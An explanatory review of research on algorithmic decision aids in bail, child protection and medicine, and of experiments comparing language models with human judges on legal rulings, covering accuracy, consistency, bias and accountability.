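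Hospitals have a test result to learn from only when a doctor orders the test. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer's *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022) compared doctors' decisions to test for heart attack with an algorithm's estimates of risk, using later health outcomes for patients who weren't tested. Doctors tested some patients who were predictably at low risk and did not benefit. They also failed to test some who were predictably at high risk and later suffered serious harm, including death. Comparing shifts on which doctors tested more or fewer patients, much like comparing lenient and strict judges, supported these findings. A hospital that ordered fewer tests overall could reduce unnecessary testing but leave more high-risk patients untested.

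Other medical evidence is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and colleagues (2021), who found that most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by any measurable difference in how much patients would benefit. But they also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more. In an earlier draft, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) mention a child-maltreatment hotline where call workers were more likely to override a recommendation if its score was wrong. People can therefore catch some of an algorithm's errors, even if most judges in the bail study added more errors than they removed.

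### Compliance and the recorded outcome

Records from before a tool existed can't show how people would react to it. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that bad overrides by judges would reduce their algorithm's benefits and that good ones could increase them. Researchers can observe such reactions only once a tool is in use, as in a randomised bail trial in Wisconsin and in courts in Kentucky and Virginia that adopted risk scores.

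The recorded outcome may also be a poor measure of what matters. A defendant who confuses two dates and comes to court a day late may count as a failure to appear, like one who flees the country. Rearrests depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Two people who spend a month in jail count equally towards the jailing rate, even if only one loses a job or a home.

Even with good measures, how many people judges release can matter more than which people they release. Angelova and colleagues calculate that using the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, worth about $2.8 million on the lowest available estimates of their cost. Releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year, and they value the resulting earnings and government benefits at about $58 million.

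They point out that the misconduct rate among released defendants would also fall, from 15.9% to 14.7%. But because more people would be released, the number committing misconduct would rise from about 13.2 to 14.7 per 100 defendants. For every 100 defendants, the city would keep 17 more people out of jail and have one or two more cases of misconduct. An algorithm that predicts misconduct cannot determine whether that tradeoff is a good one.

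## Randomised trials of decision aids

Kleinberg and colleagues had to simulate what would have happened if New York's judges had followed an algorithm. A randomised trial needs fewer assumptions because researchers randomly choose the cases in which the decision-maker sees the aid. The two groups of cases should then be alike on average in every other way, including facts missing from the records, such as a defendant's tattoos. If outcomes are better in one group by more than chance would explain, the aid is the likely reason.

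Comparing a court before and after it adopts an aid is less reliable than a randomised trial. If judges start using risk scores in January and fewer defendants miss hearings that year, the scores may have helped, but so may the text reminders the court introduced in March.

Randomised trials of decision aids usually compare people who have the aid with people who don't, and seldom test the aid on its own. The law often requires a person to make the final decision. A trial can therefore find that giving judges a score changed nothing, even if decisions based on the score alone would have been much better or much worse. Trials also measure the effect of having access to an aid, whether or not anyone uses it. Courts and hospitals often need to know this effect, because they can install a program but can't easily make people use it well.

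### A judge in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial of a bail tool in Dane County, Wisconsin. At the first hearing after an arrest, a judge either releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. The choice doesn't fully determine who goes home, because some people pay the bail and others stay in jail despite a signature bond, for example because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

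The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines the three scores with other information, such as the county's resources, to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The judge saw the scores and the recommendation in a random half of cases.

An earlier version of the paper, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), shows how often the judge and the tool agreed in 1,891 first arrests.

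| | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge chose a signature bond, tool chose cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, tool chose a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendations raised the judge's agreement with them from 69.9% to 75.5%. The judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without them, so the tool mainly affected which defendants had to pay, rather than how many.

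The researchers counted it as a mistake when the judge set cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then got into trouble. They counted mistakes separately for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. On all three, the judge made mistakes about as often with the tool as without it.

Agreement rose only slightly, which limited how much the tool could help. If the judge switched to the tool's recommendation in six cases out of 100, and three of those switches were right and three were wrong, the errors would cancel the gains.

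Researchers can use randomisation to measure whether mistakes became more or less common, even though they can't observe how someone given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. In a made-up trial with 1,000 defendants in each group, a judge without a tool gives signature bonds to 700, of whom 600 stay out of trouble. With the tool, she gives them to 720, and 615 stay out of trouble. Because the groups are alike, about the same number in each would stay out of trouble if everyone got a signature bond. If that number is 800, she set cash bail needlessly for 200 people without the tool and 185 with it. If it is 850, the figures are 250 and 235. In both cases, the tool prevented 15 needless bails. It also led to five more releases that ended in trouble, so she made ten fewer mistakes overall.

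This calculation works only if the tool affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. If the judge told a defendant that he had a high score and the warning made him turn up to court, the calculation would be wrong.

### What the tool would have done alone

The tool never decided a case by itself in Dane County. But it produced a recommendation for every case, even when the judge didn't see it, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate the best and worst results the tool might have had if it had decided alone.

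Only the cases where the judge and the tool disagree matter for comparing them, because when they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Deciding without the tool, the judge was more lenient than it recommended in about 20 of 100 cases and harsher in about 10. The outcomes in the following table are invented to show the method.

| | Judge's mistakes | Tool's mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 people to whom only the judge gave a signature bond, of whom 4 missed court | 4 | 16 |
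| 10 people for whom only the judge set cash bail, if all would have come to court on a signature bond | 10 | 0 |
| The same 10 people, if none would have come to court | 0 | 10 |

The first row uses known outcomes, because the judge gave all 20 people signature bonds. Nobody knows how the other ten would have behaved if given them. At best, the tool would have made two more mistakes than the judge (16 against 14), and at worst 22 more (26 against 4). In the real trial, the researchers narrowed the range by using both groups of cases, because the judge's decisions in each group revealed outcomes that those in the other didn't.

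The result also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let c be the harm of a needless cash bail divided by the harm of a missed court date. In the invented example, the least by which the tool's total harm could exceed the judge's is

16c − 4 − 10c = 6c − 4.

The tool is therefore certainly worse than the judge if c is above two thirds. Below that, either could be better.

The real thresholds also allow for sampling error. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was better than the tool if a needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a new violent crime. If both mistakes count equally, the tool was clearly worse on violent crime, but the result for missed court dates is uncertain. They nevertheless write in the 2024 paper's introduction that the tool was worse on both. Someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as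 bad as a needless bail can't tell from these data which was better. The tool wasn't clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100 for weighing the two mistakes.

The tool's main fault was that its recommendations were too harsh. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. Following the tool would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did, especially for people who weren't white, and the researchers found no clear evidence that it would have prevented more misconduct.

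This is consistent with Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges did worse than an algorithm releasing the same share of defendants. The Wisconsin study tested the tool's recommendations at the tool's own, stricter threshold. The scores could rank defendants well and still lead to bad recommendations if the formula that turns them into advice sets too strict a threshold for release. The county could relax that threshold without changing the scores.

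The researchers also looked for the best way to combine the judge and the tool. The rule they found for new crimes would show the judge the recommendation only when the scores for missing court and new crime were fairly high and the tool flagged a risk of violence. It would reduce the error rate by only about one percentage point.

They then told Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, to act as a judge in Dane County, and gave it the facts that the tool uses. It too was harsher than the judge, and would have set needless cash bail substantially more often in every group they examined. But the comparison isn't fair, because the model had only a dozen facts about each person, while a judge holds a hearing. A 2024 model's results also tell us little about how newer models would perform.

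The trial evidence is also provisional. The researchers analysed about 40% of the enrolled cases and present the results as an illustration of their method. All the decisions came from one judge, who may have been unusually good or stubborn. The study also treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would misbehave on a signature bond, even if paying bail would cost that person money without preventing the misbehaviour.

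### Social workers with a risk score

A trial in child protection had a more encouraging result. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a large Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss reports of possible abuse or neglect. They have minutes to decide whether to send an investigator, and they send one for about 30% of reports.

For a random half of households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. It predicted the child's chance of entering foster care within two years, which was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection, most of which the workers could already look up. It did not take the new report into account, so a child with no history could have a low score even if the caller described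 sexual abuse, which the county must investigate by law.

The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which don't depend on social workers' opinions. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
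| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-priority admissions | 54.3 | −6.9 | 0.112 |
| Injuries | 16.6 | −3.4 | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 13.7 | −1.6 | 0.335 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | −3.4 | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment identified by a doctor | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.585 |

All six measures fell, injuries by 21%, though chance could plausibly explain any one of these changes. An index combining them fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). That decrease is about a ninth of the gap between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who didn't.

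Grimon and Mills chose the six measures before the trial but not how to combine them. Most of the other methods they tried gave similar results, and the weakest result had a p-value of 0.10. In 11% of the cases where workers should have been able to see the score, it was temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about the same as children whose workers were not meant to see it, which is some evidence that the score made the difference. The trial is reasonable evidence that the score protected children, but a second trial could easily find a smaller effect or none.

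With the score available, the teams seem to have become better at telling which reports they could safely leave. Children they chose not to investigate later suffered less harm than when the score was unavailable, although the difference was borderline significant. Among children they did investigate, the share found to have injuries rose from 6% to about 11%. The teams didn't investigate more families or shift their investigations towards children with high scores.

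A high score isn't always a reason to investigate. Within the previous year, the county had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, and another visit to them might have added little. The workers may have been judging how much a visit would help rather than how much danger a child was in.

The teams' notes suggest another explanation. When workers had the score, they mentioned siblings and custody more often and used more words such as "new" and "prior", which may mean that they were comparing the new report with the family's past. The score summarised old records that take time and attention to look through, so it may have freed the workers to discuss what had changed. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

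The score may also have reduced unequal treatment. Without it, Black children with below-median risk scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, a gap that nearly disappeared when the score was used. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Differences in harm between richer and poorer children, and between some other groups, also appeared to shrink, though the reductions weren't statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for these differences because of a software problem, which Grimon and Mills later corrected.

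The researchers couldn't test the score alone, because it couldn't legally be used on its own to decide which families to investigate. Instead they estimated how the score alone would have performed, and concluded that workers using it would probably have done better. Random assignment guards against bias in the comparison between the two groups of children, but not in the same way in this estimate.

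A trial in Northampton County, described in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, gave supervisors a risk score for a random selection of 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Unlike the Colorado teams, the supervisors acted more on high scores. More of the highest-risk children entered foster care or received services, while little changed for the others. Reports of maltreatment then fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened.

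A fall in reports is weaker evidence of safety than a fall in injuries, because a child who moves to foster care has different adults watching her and may be less likely to be reported even if she is no safer. In Colorado, hospital visits fell without a clear change in the number of later reports. Foster care can also harm a child by separating her from her family, so the number of placements doesn't show whether the children were better off.

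### Good advice ignored and bad advice followed

People can misuse an aid by ignoring good advice (under-reliance) or following bad advice (over-reliance). Wang and Baiocchi (2026) cite evidence of both in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. Doctors who see too many warnings may stop reading them, which is called alert fatigue. Others may come to accept any advice the aid gives, which is called automation bias.

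The harm from each depends on how often the person and the aid disagree and which of them is right. Suppose an aid answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a doctor answers 70 correctly on her own. If their mistakes are unrelated, the results are as follows.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor right | 56 | 14 |
| Doctor wrong | 24 | 6 |

She and the aid disagree on 38 questions. She gets 80 right if she always follows the aid and 70 if she always ignores it. Tossing a coin whenever they disagree would give her 75 on average, and always knowing which to trust would give her 94. To beat the aid, she has to settle more than 24 of the 38 disagreements (about 63%) correctly.

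Telling her to trust the aid more or less isn't enough for her to do that. More trust helps on the 24 questions where the aid is right and hurts on the 14 where it is wrong, so she needs some information about which disagreements the aid is right about. The Colorado workers had this information because they knew about the new report, which the score didn't account for. They also knew what the score left out, so they could tell when their own information mattered. Private information is not enough by itself, since the judge in Dane County also had some, but seeing the recommendation didn't lead to fewer mistakes.

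In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with a machine did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the machine, and worse than the better one when the machine outperformed people. This fits the example. A doctor who is less accurate than her aid but habitually trusts her own judgment will reject many of its correct answers. A doctor who is more accurate than her aid loses less by trusting herself, and can still use it to catch some of her mistakes. Grimon and Mills consider their results consistent with the meta-analysis because their workers had an advantage over the algorithm and understood what went into it.

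A doctor using a decision aid can do worse than the aid alone and still do better than she would without it. In the example, the doctor who gets 76 questions right with the aid doesn't make full use of its advice, but her patients are better off than when she got 70 right. The aid alone would have scored 80, but that comparison matters only if the hospital could legally and safely let the aid decide.

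### Better decisions and better health

Decision aids often advise one person on a decision that affects another, as when a doctor receives an alert meant to help her patient. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 149 were medical. The aids they mention include programs that check electrocardiograms for signs of heart disease, check newborns' brain recordings for signs of seizures, or help doctors plan care after a stroke.

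Trials of clinical decision aids can measure the process of care, such as diagnostic errors or whether doctors follow guidelines, or patients' health. An aid can greatly improve the process with little visible effect on health. Suppose 100 patients at a clinic should be taking a certain drug, and reminders raise the number who receive it from 60 to 80. If the drug prevents one death for every 50 people who take it, the 20 extra prescriptions prevent 0.4 deaths on average. A trial in this clinic could find a clear improvement in prescribing and no detectable change in deaths, even though the reminders would be worth having across a whole country.

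Improved prescribing can also bring no benefit at all, if the guideline is wrong for these patients or they don't take the drug.

A trial that finds no benefit can be just as hard to interpret. Wang and Baiocchi point out that good advice may be presented in an unhelpful form. An accurate warning of a dangerous infection won't help the patient if it appears after the doctor has left for the day, or among forty other warnings. Before discarding the aid, a hospital would want to know whether doctors saw the warning, whether they acted on it, and whether acting on it helped.

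Researchers have begun to study general-purpose language models as diagnostic aids. The distinction between process measures and patient outcomes applies here too, because a doctor's score on written cases is a process measure. If patients use such a model themselves, it can fail to help at more steps. A patient has to mention the right symptoms, understand the answer and act on it. Even the first step is hard if she doesn't realise that her swollen leg and her breathlessness are connected.

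Language models also change more often than most older tools. Wang and Baiocchi designed their methods for aids that give a single recommendation and stay the same throughout a trial, though they think the same concerns about people's behaviour apply to language models. If a company replaces its model every few months, the version tested in a two-year trial may no longer be available when a hospital reads the results.

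### How people change with use

An aid can also change the person who uses it. Wang and Baiocchi argue that trials usually ignore this, since only 51 of the 274 they reviewed accounted for it. They propose measuring four effects. An example with four equally skilled doctors can illustrate them.

| Doctor's experience of the aid | Errors per 100 patients today |
| --- | --- |
| Has never had it | 20 |
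| Has it for the first time today | 15 |
| Has had it for six months | 18 |
| Had it for six months and lost it today | 24 |

The second doctor makes five fewer errors than the first, which is the immediate effect. The third makes three more errors than the second, perhaps because doctors have stopped checking the advice. This is the habituation effect. Adding the two gives what Wang and Baiocchi call the global effect, two fewer errors, which is what a hospital would gain by adopting the aid permanently. The skilling effect is the four more errors the fourth doctor makes than the first, because she has lost some of her ability to manage without help.

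A short trial would measure the benefit of five fewer errors but end before most of its decline. A longer trial could also mislead if it randomised patients rather than doctors, because each doctor would use the aid for some patients and not for others. The patients without it would then have a doctor who was used to having it. If using the aid for half her patients weakened a doctor's skills as much as using it for all of them, the trial would compare 18 errors with the aid to 24 without it and show a benefit of six. The true benefit would be two, and the other four would come from the harm the aid had done to her skills.

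Bias can also make an aid look less useful than it is. If doctors learn from the aid and make better decisions even when they can't see it, the comparison group improves too.

To separate these effects, Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomly assigning doctors to several groups. Some would always have the aid, some would never have it, some would start using it at different dates, and some would have it at first and lose it at different dates. But such a trial may need many more doctors for equally precise results, and some hospitals might object to taking away an aid that seems to work.

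Both of the trials described in detail above could have this problem. In Dane County the same judge decided cases with and without the tool. Researchers who analysed the trial earlier found no evidence that seeing the tool in one case affected decisions in later ones, but acknowledged that their test might have missed such an effect. In Colorado the same workers discussed both groups of families. Grimon and Mills found similar benefits in each of the first three quarters of the trial, which suggests that the workers weren't changing much. They found no benefit in the last quarter, possibly because there was too little time left to observe hospital visits. They argue that if workers did learn from the score, the trial understated its benefit. But the trial overstated the benefit if workers became less careful when they had no score.

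Designers could try to make learning more likely. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, analyse a mathematical model in which an algorithm chooses which test results a doctor sees, and the doctor interprets them. In their example there are three tests. The true weights that the results should have in her prediction are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but she gives them weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Her expected squared error is the sum of

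(true weight − her weight)² for each test she sees, and (true weight)² for each test she doesn't.

Her error is 0.2525 with all three tests but only 0.14 with none, because she badly misreads the first test, even though it is the most informative. Her error is lowest, at 0.0925, when she sees only the second and third. An algorithm designed to help her with one patient would therefore hide the first test from her.

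The best choice changes if she will see more patients and can learn from them. Suppose she discovers a test's true weight after using it once. With all three tests, her expected errors for three successive patients are 0.2525, 0 and 0. With only the second and third tests, they are 0.0925, 0.09 and 0.09. By the third patient, her total error is lower with all three tests. This assumes that she finds out how her predictions turned out, which many doctors don't. Later patients also benefit at the expense of the first, whose expected error is almost three times what it would have been with the other two tests alone.

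## Language models and judges deciding the same legal cases

In the Wisconsin and Colorado trials, researchers could check decisions against later events, such as a missed court date or a child's injury. Most legal rulings can't be checked this way. If a court decides that a contract lets a seller keep a deposit, no later event shows whether the court was right. Researchers have therefore given language models cases that human judges had already decided in experiments, and compared both sets of rulings with what the law seemed to require.

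A legally correct ruling can still be a bad one. If a bylaw bans vehicles from a park, a judge who fines an ambulance driver has applied the bylaw correctly, but few people would approve of the ruling. Legal scholars call judges formalist if they follow the rules strictly, and contrast them with judges who also respond to fairness or sympathy. A formalist judge doesn't necessarily satisfy the axioms of rational choice, but she is like a fixed formula in that facts irrelevant to the rule don't change her decision.

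### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The briefs focused on one easily understood point of law. The researchers varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with a precedent (an earlier ruling on the same point) and whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically, which was legally irrelevant to the appeal. Each judge saw one of the four versions.

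Judges upheld the lower court's decision at rates that differed by 45 percent between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with 31 of the judges on the same appeal. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did.

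Posner and Saran then tried to make the model decide more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. The model mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited.

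The experiment was too small to show that judges ignore precedent. With about 15 judges in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 35 percentage points, so the experiment might have missed a fairly large effect. Spamann and Klöhn also describe the precedent as weak, so judges could give it little weight without disregarding the law, and a model that followed it closely wasn't necessarily reasoning better.

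### Which state's law applies to a car accident

Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, tested 61 federal judges on a more ordinary case, a car accident in Kansas or Nebraska. The judges had to decide which state's law applied. Some decided as if they sat in Wyoming, which has a clear rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Others decided as if they sat in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute applies. That may be the state where both parties live.

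Judges followed Wyoming's rule about 77% of the time and South Dakota's standard less than half the time. Sympathy for either side had no detectable effect. Klerman and Spamann reported in an earlier version of their paper that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap on damages. In their 2023 summary, *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, they add that judges who were supposed to apply the looser standard tended to rely on the place of the accident anyway.

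In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave this case to newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, under both the rule and the standard. Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that the human judges had been inconsistent and had sometimes got the facts or the law wrong (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

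### What counted as correct

*Silicon Formalism* adopts Klerman and Spamann's definition of an error as any departure from the law. It acknowledges that this definition is questionable when the law is a standard, because a judge who reaches an unexpected answer may be using the discretion the standard gives her. Some of the judges' supposed errors under South Dakota's standard may therefore have been legitimate decisions. The comparison is fairest under Wyoming's rule, where the judges departed from a clear answer about 23% of the time and the two models never did.

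The models may also have had an advantage over the judges. Klerman and Spamann's paper was public years before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the model may have learned from text that described the case and its intended answer.

The law doesn't always have an intended answer. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) asked several language models to translate provisions of the European Union's AI Act into formal logic, so that a computer could apply them without ambiguity. The models split evenly on whether the Act prohibits police from using a system that sorts people by race based on their physical features. Legal commentators disagree about this too. Each translation would give consistent rulings, but whether police could use the system would depend on which translation the computer applied.

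### If the judges were wrong

Suppose two people with identical injuries bring identical claims in Wyoming, and each goes before a different judge. If each judge follows the rule with probability 0.77, the chance that they apply different states' laws is

2 × 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 0.35.

In about a third of such pairs, one victim could receive full compensation while the other's award is capped, only because they were assigned different judges. The two newer models would have treated both victims the same way.

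Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar difference in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed far less noise than laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Katz and Zamir regard consistency as generally a virtue, but one drawback they discuss is that a consistent decision-maker repeats its mistakes. If a model misreads the law on one type of claim, everyone with that type of claim gets the wrong ruling. When judges disagree about the law, at least some claimants get the right ruling, and the conflict may prompt a higher court to look at the question.

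*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) claims that models can sentence more accurately than judges. It compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were.

A consistent system can easily come closer to the judges' average than a typical judge does. Suppose the judges' sentences average 8 years, with a standard deviation of 3 years. A program that always answers "10 years" is 2 years from the average, which is closer than the typical judge, and it never reads the case. If the judges as a group are too harsh, a model that matches their average is too harsh as well. The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argues that a model closer to the judges' average is probably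 closer to any plausible one.

### If the judges were right to depart from the rules

Posner suggests that the models' consistency may be a weakness. He points out that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asks, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The 2025 summary argues that experienced judges depart from rules because they know when a rule would give an unjust result, and that such departures are an essential part of judging. It suggests that a model like GPT-4o might be useful where the law should be applied strictly and emotion could cloud a judge's view, but Posner and Saran add in a note that they doubt there are many such cases.

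This argument assumes that the judges' departures improved the results, and the experiments give only limited support for that. A likeable defendant in a war crimes appeal does not make the lower court's reading of the law less sound. The influence of sympathy also did not reappear in the car accident experiment, which had about twice as many judges. The judges in South Dakota who applied the law of the place of the accident were using a rigid rule where the law gave them discretion, perhaps out of habit, rather than softening a harsh one.

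The awards of full compensation fit Posner's view better. A judge may think it unfair that an injured person can't recover all her losses. Something similar may happen in real cases. In *Bias in Choice of Law*, Klerman found some evidence in records of vehicle accident cases that courts choose the law that favours the plaintiff.

But whether full compensation is a better outcome depends on whose interests we count. Suppose a woman has lost $600,000 and the cap on damages is $250,000. A judge who ignores the cap makes her $350,000 better off and costs the other driver's insurer the same amount. If many judges do this, insurers may raise premiums for every driver, and those drivers are not in court to object. A legislature may have set the cap to prevent such increases.

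Neither experiment measured any of these effects. The cases were simulated, so nobody received compensation or went to prison because of a ruling. The judges also faced no appeals or public criticism, and Klerman and Spamann think such outside pressures may be much of what makes judges follow the law. Researchers would have to follow real litigants, and probably people outside the case, to find out which way of deciding leaves people better off.

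### Reasons on paper

In the war crimes experiment, the defendant's character seems to have influenced the result, but the judges never mentioned it in their written reasons, which covered precedent, other legal points and policy. Judges who depart from a rule for a good reason could explain it in their opinions. If they don't, the losing party can't answer that reason on appeal.

A model's reasons may be no more informative. Posner notes that the plausible legal arguments language models write may not be what produced their decisions. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), people rated how comprehensive a model's reasoning was in 60 answers about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The ratings had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the model had correctly predicted the court's ruling. The study was small, but it suggests that a thorough-looking opinion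 is little reason to trust the result.

Posner would still prefer that a person decide close cases. He said in the lecture that if a decision comes down to tossing a coin, a human should toss it, because people can then argue about the result. This is an argument for accountability, and it would apply even if the model reached the better result more often.

### Formalism on request

Katz and Zamir's experiments suggest that models are not formalist in every setting. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, while those told to decide by what was just disregarded the legal rules. People given the same cases balanced the two. So the person who writes a model's instructions may settle how much a legal rule counts against hardship, which judges normally decide case by case.

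Other prompts had smaller effects. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less formalist, whereas Posner and Saran had little success with similar prompts. Adding precedents barely changed the models' answers, although precedent had strongly affected GPT-4o's answers in the war crimes appeal, so the effect of precedent may depend on the case.

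Katz also studied what happens when one party to a contract falls into real hardship. His research page, *AI and the Law*, describes how people sometimes give up their rights or share the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared losses, and it treated strict enforcement as the right answer both legally and morally.

Newer models can also err in the opposite direction. *JusticeAxis* (2026) scores models by whether their rulings are closest to the benchmark's reference answer, a rigid application of the rule, or discretion with no legal basis.

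| Model | Closest to the right answer | Too rigid | Discretion without a legal basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34% | 20% | 45% |

The three weaker models departed from the law without grounds more often than they followed it too rigidly. For a system that searched legal sources, 18% of rulings were too rigid and under 2% lacked a legal basis. The scores depend on the benchmark's limit for proper discretion, and Posner and a strict formalist would disagree about where that limit belongs.

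Judges must also respond to argument. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue that a judge is bad if she never changes her mind or always sides with the better advocate. They test models on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the original judges disagreed, varying the skill of the advocates on each side. If a model's rulings depend heavily on that skill, the party who can afford better advocates will tend to win. Posner and Saran's experiments couldn't reveal this weakness because they didn't vary how well each side argued.

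### Whom the models favour

Many legal questions depend on what is "reasonable". In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 language models 25 such questions and compared their answers with those of 500 people. About half of the people gave reasonable amounts, and the other half gave ideal amounts. The questions included how many days the government can detain an immigrant before removal, how many weeks police can track a suspect by GPS without a warrant, and how many months an employer can stop a former employee from working for a competitor.

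The models' answers broadly tracked people's but were more uniform, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. They also tended to favour the government and corporations more than people did, and their answers were closer to those of people who were white, male, older and more educated.

A skew like this is more serious when a model's answers are uniform. Suppose people's views of a reasonable detention range from 10 to 50 days and average 30, while a model's answer is nearly always 40. The model's decisions would be consistent, but detainees would spend an average of ten more days in detention than if people decided their cases.

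Patel and colleagues call their findings suggestive and want more systematic research. They gave the models little context and told them to answer without reasoning, so a model that reasoned through the facts of a real case might answer differently. An answer that differs from public opinion is also not necessarily wrong.

In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested whether irrelevant facts affect models as much as they affect people. In one example, the model rates the moral character of a student whose classmate either returns her iPad or breaks it. The table compares five models with results from earlier research on people, excluding cases where a model gave no usable answer.

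| Effect | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in moral rating when someone becomes a victim (9-point scale) | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.9 |
| Award against a prestigious company, compared with an ordinary one | 3 times as large | 1.6 to 3 times as large |
| Extra prison time for a doctor who embezzles, compared with a receptionist | 8 months | −3 to +13 months |
| Rise in likelihood of a death sentence when the expert witness is from a less prestigious university (10-point scale) | 1.5 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

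An expert's university influenced the models less than it influenced people, but most models gave victims a larger moral bonus than people did. The models were also sometimes inconsistent, with Gemini 2.5 Flash awarding between $20 million and $325 million in the company case. The comparisons with people are rough because this small study from a New Jersey high school used about ten answers per model for each version of a case, and the human figures come from studies with different materials. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a language model simply applies the law and ignores everything else.

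### Keeping a promise or paying to break it

Models can also disagree with one another about what the law is for. Suppose a factory has promised a machine to a buyer for £10,000, and someone else offers £15,000. If the first buyer would lose £3,000 by buying elsewhere, the factory can break the contract, compensate him and still be £2,000 better off. Lawyers call this an efficient breach. Some, following the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, see a contract as a choice between performing it and paying damages, while others see it as a promise that the factory ought to keep.

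For *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) collected 158,388 decisions about such cases from five leading models. On identical cases, one model recommended breaking the contract 3.9% of the time and another 100% of the time. Both were highly consistent, so a test of consistency would give no reason to prefer either.

This disagreement contrasts with *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which found that people disagreed much more than models did on legal interpretation, even across model families and differently worded prompts. Models may agree about what a text ordinarily means and still disagree about what someone should do when money and a promise conflict.

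The models also recommended breach more often, by 8.9 percentage points on average, when the contract specified in advance what a party would owe for breaking it. Telling the models to act as attorneys made some more willing to recommend breach and others less. Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, argues in his summary of the study that choosing a model has become an exercise of legal judgment. A company that buys legal software may be making that choice without knowing it, and the factory's customer has no say in it.

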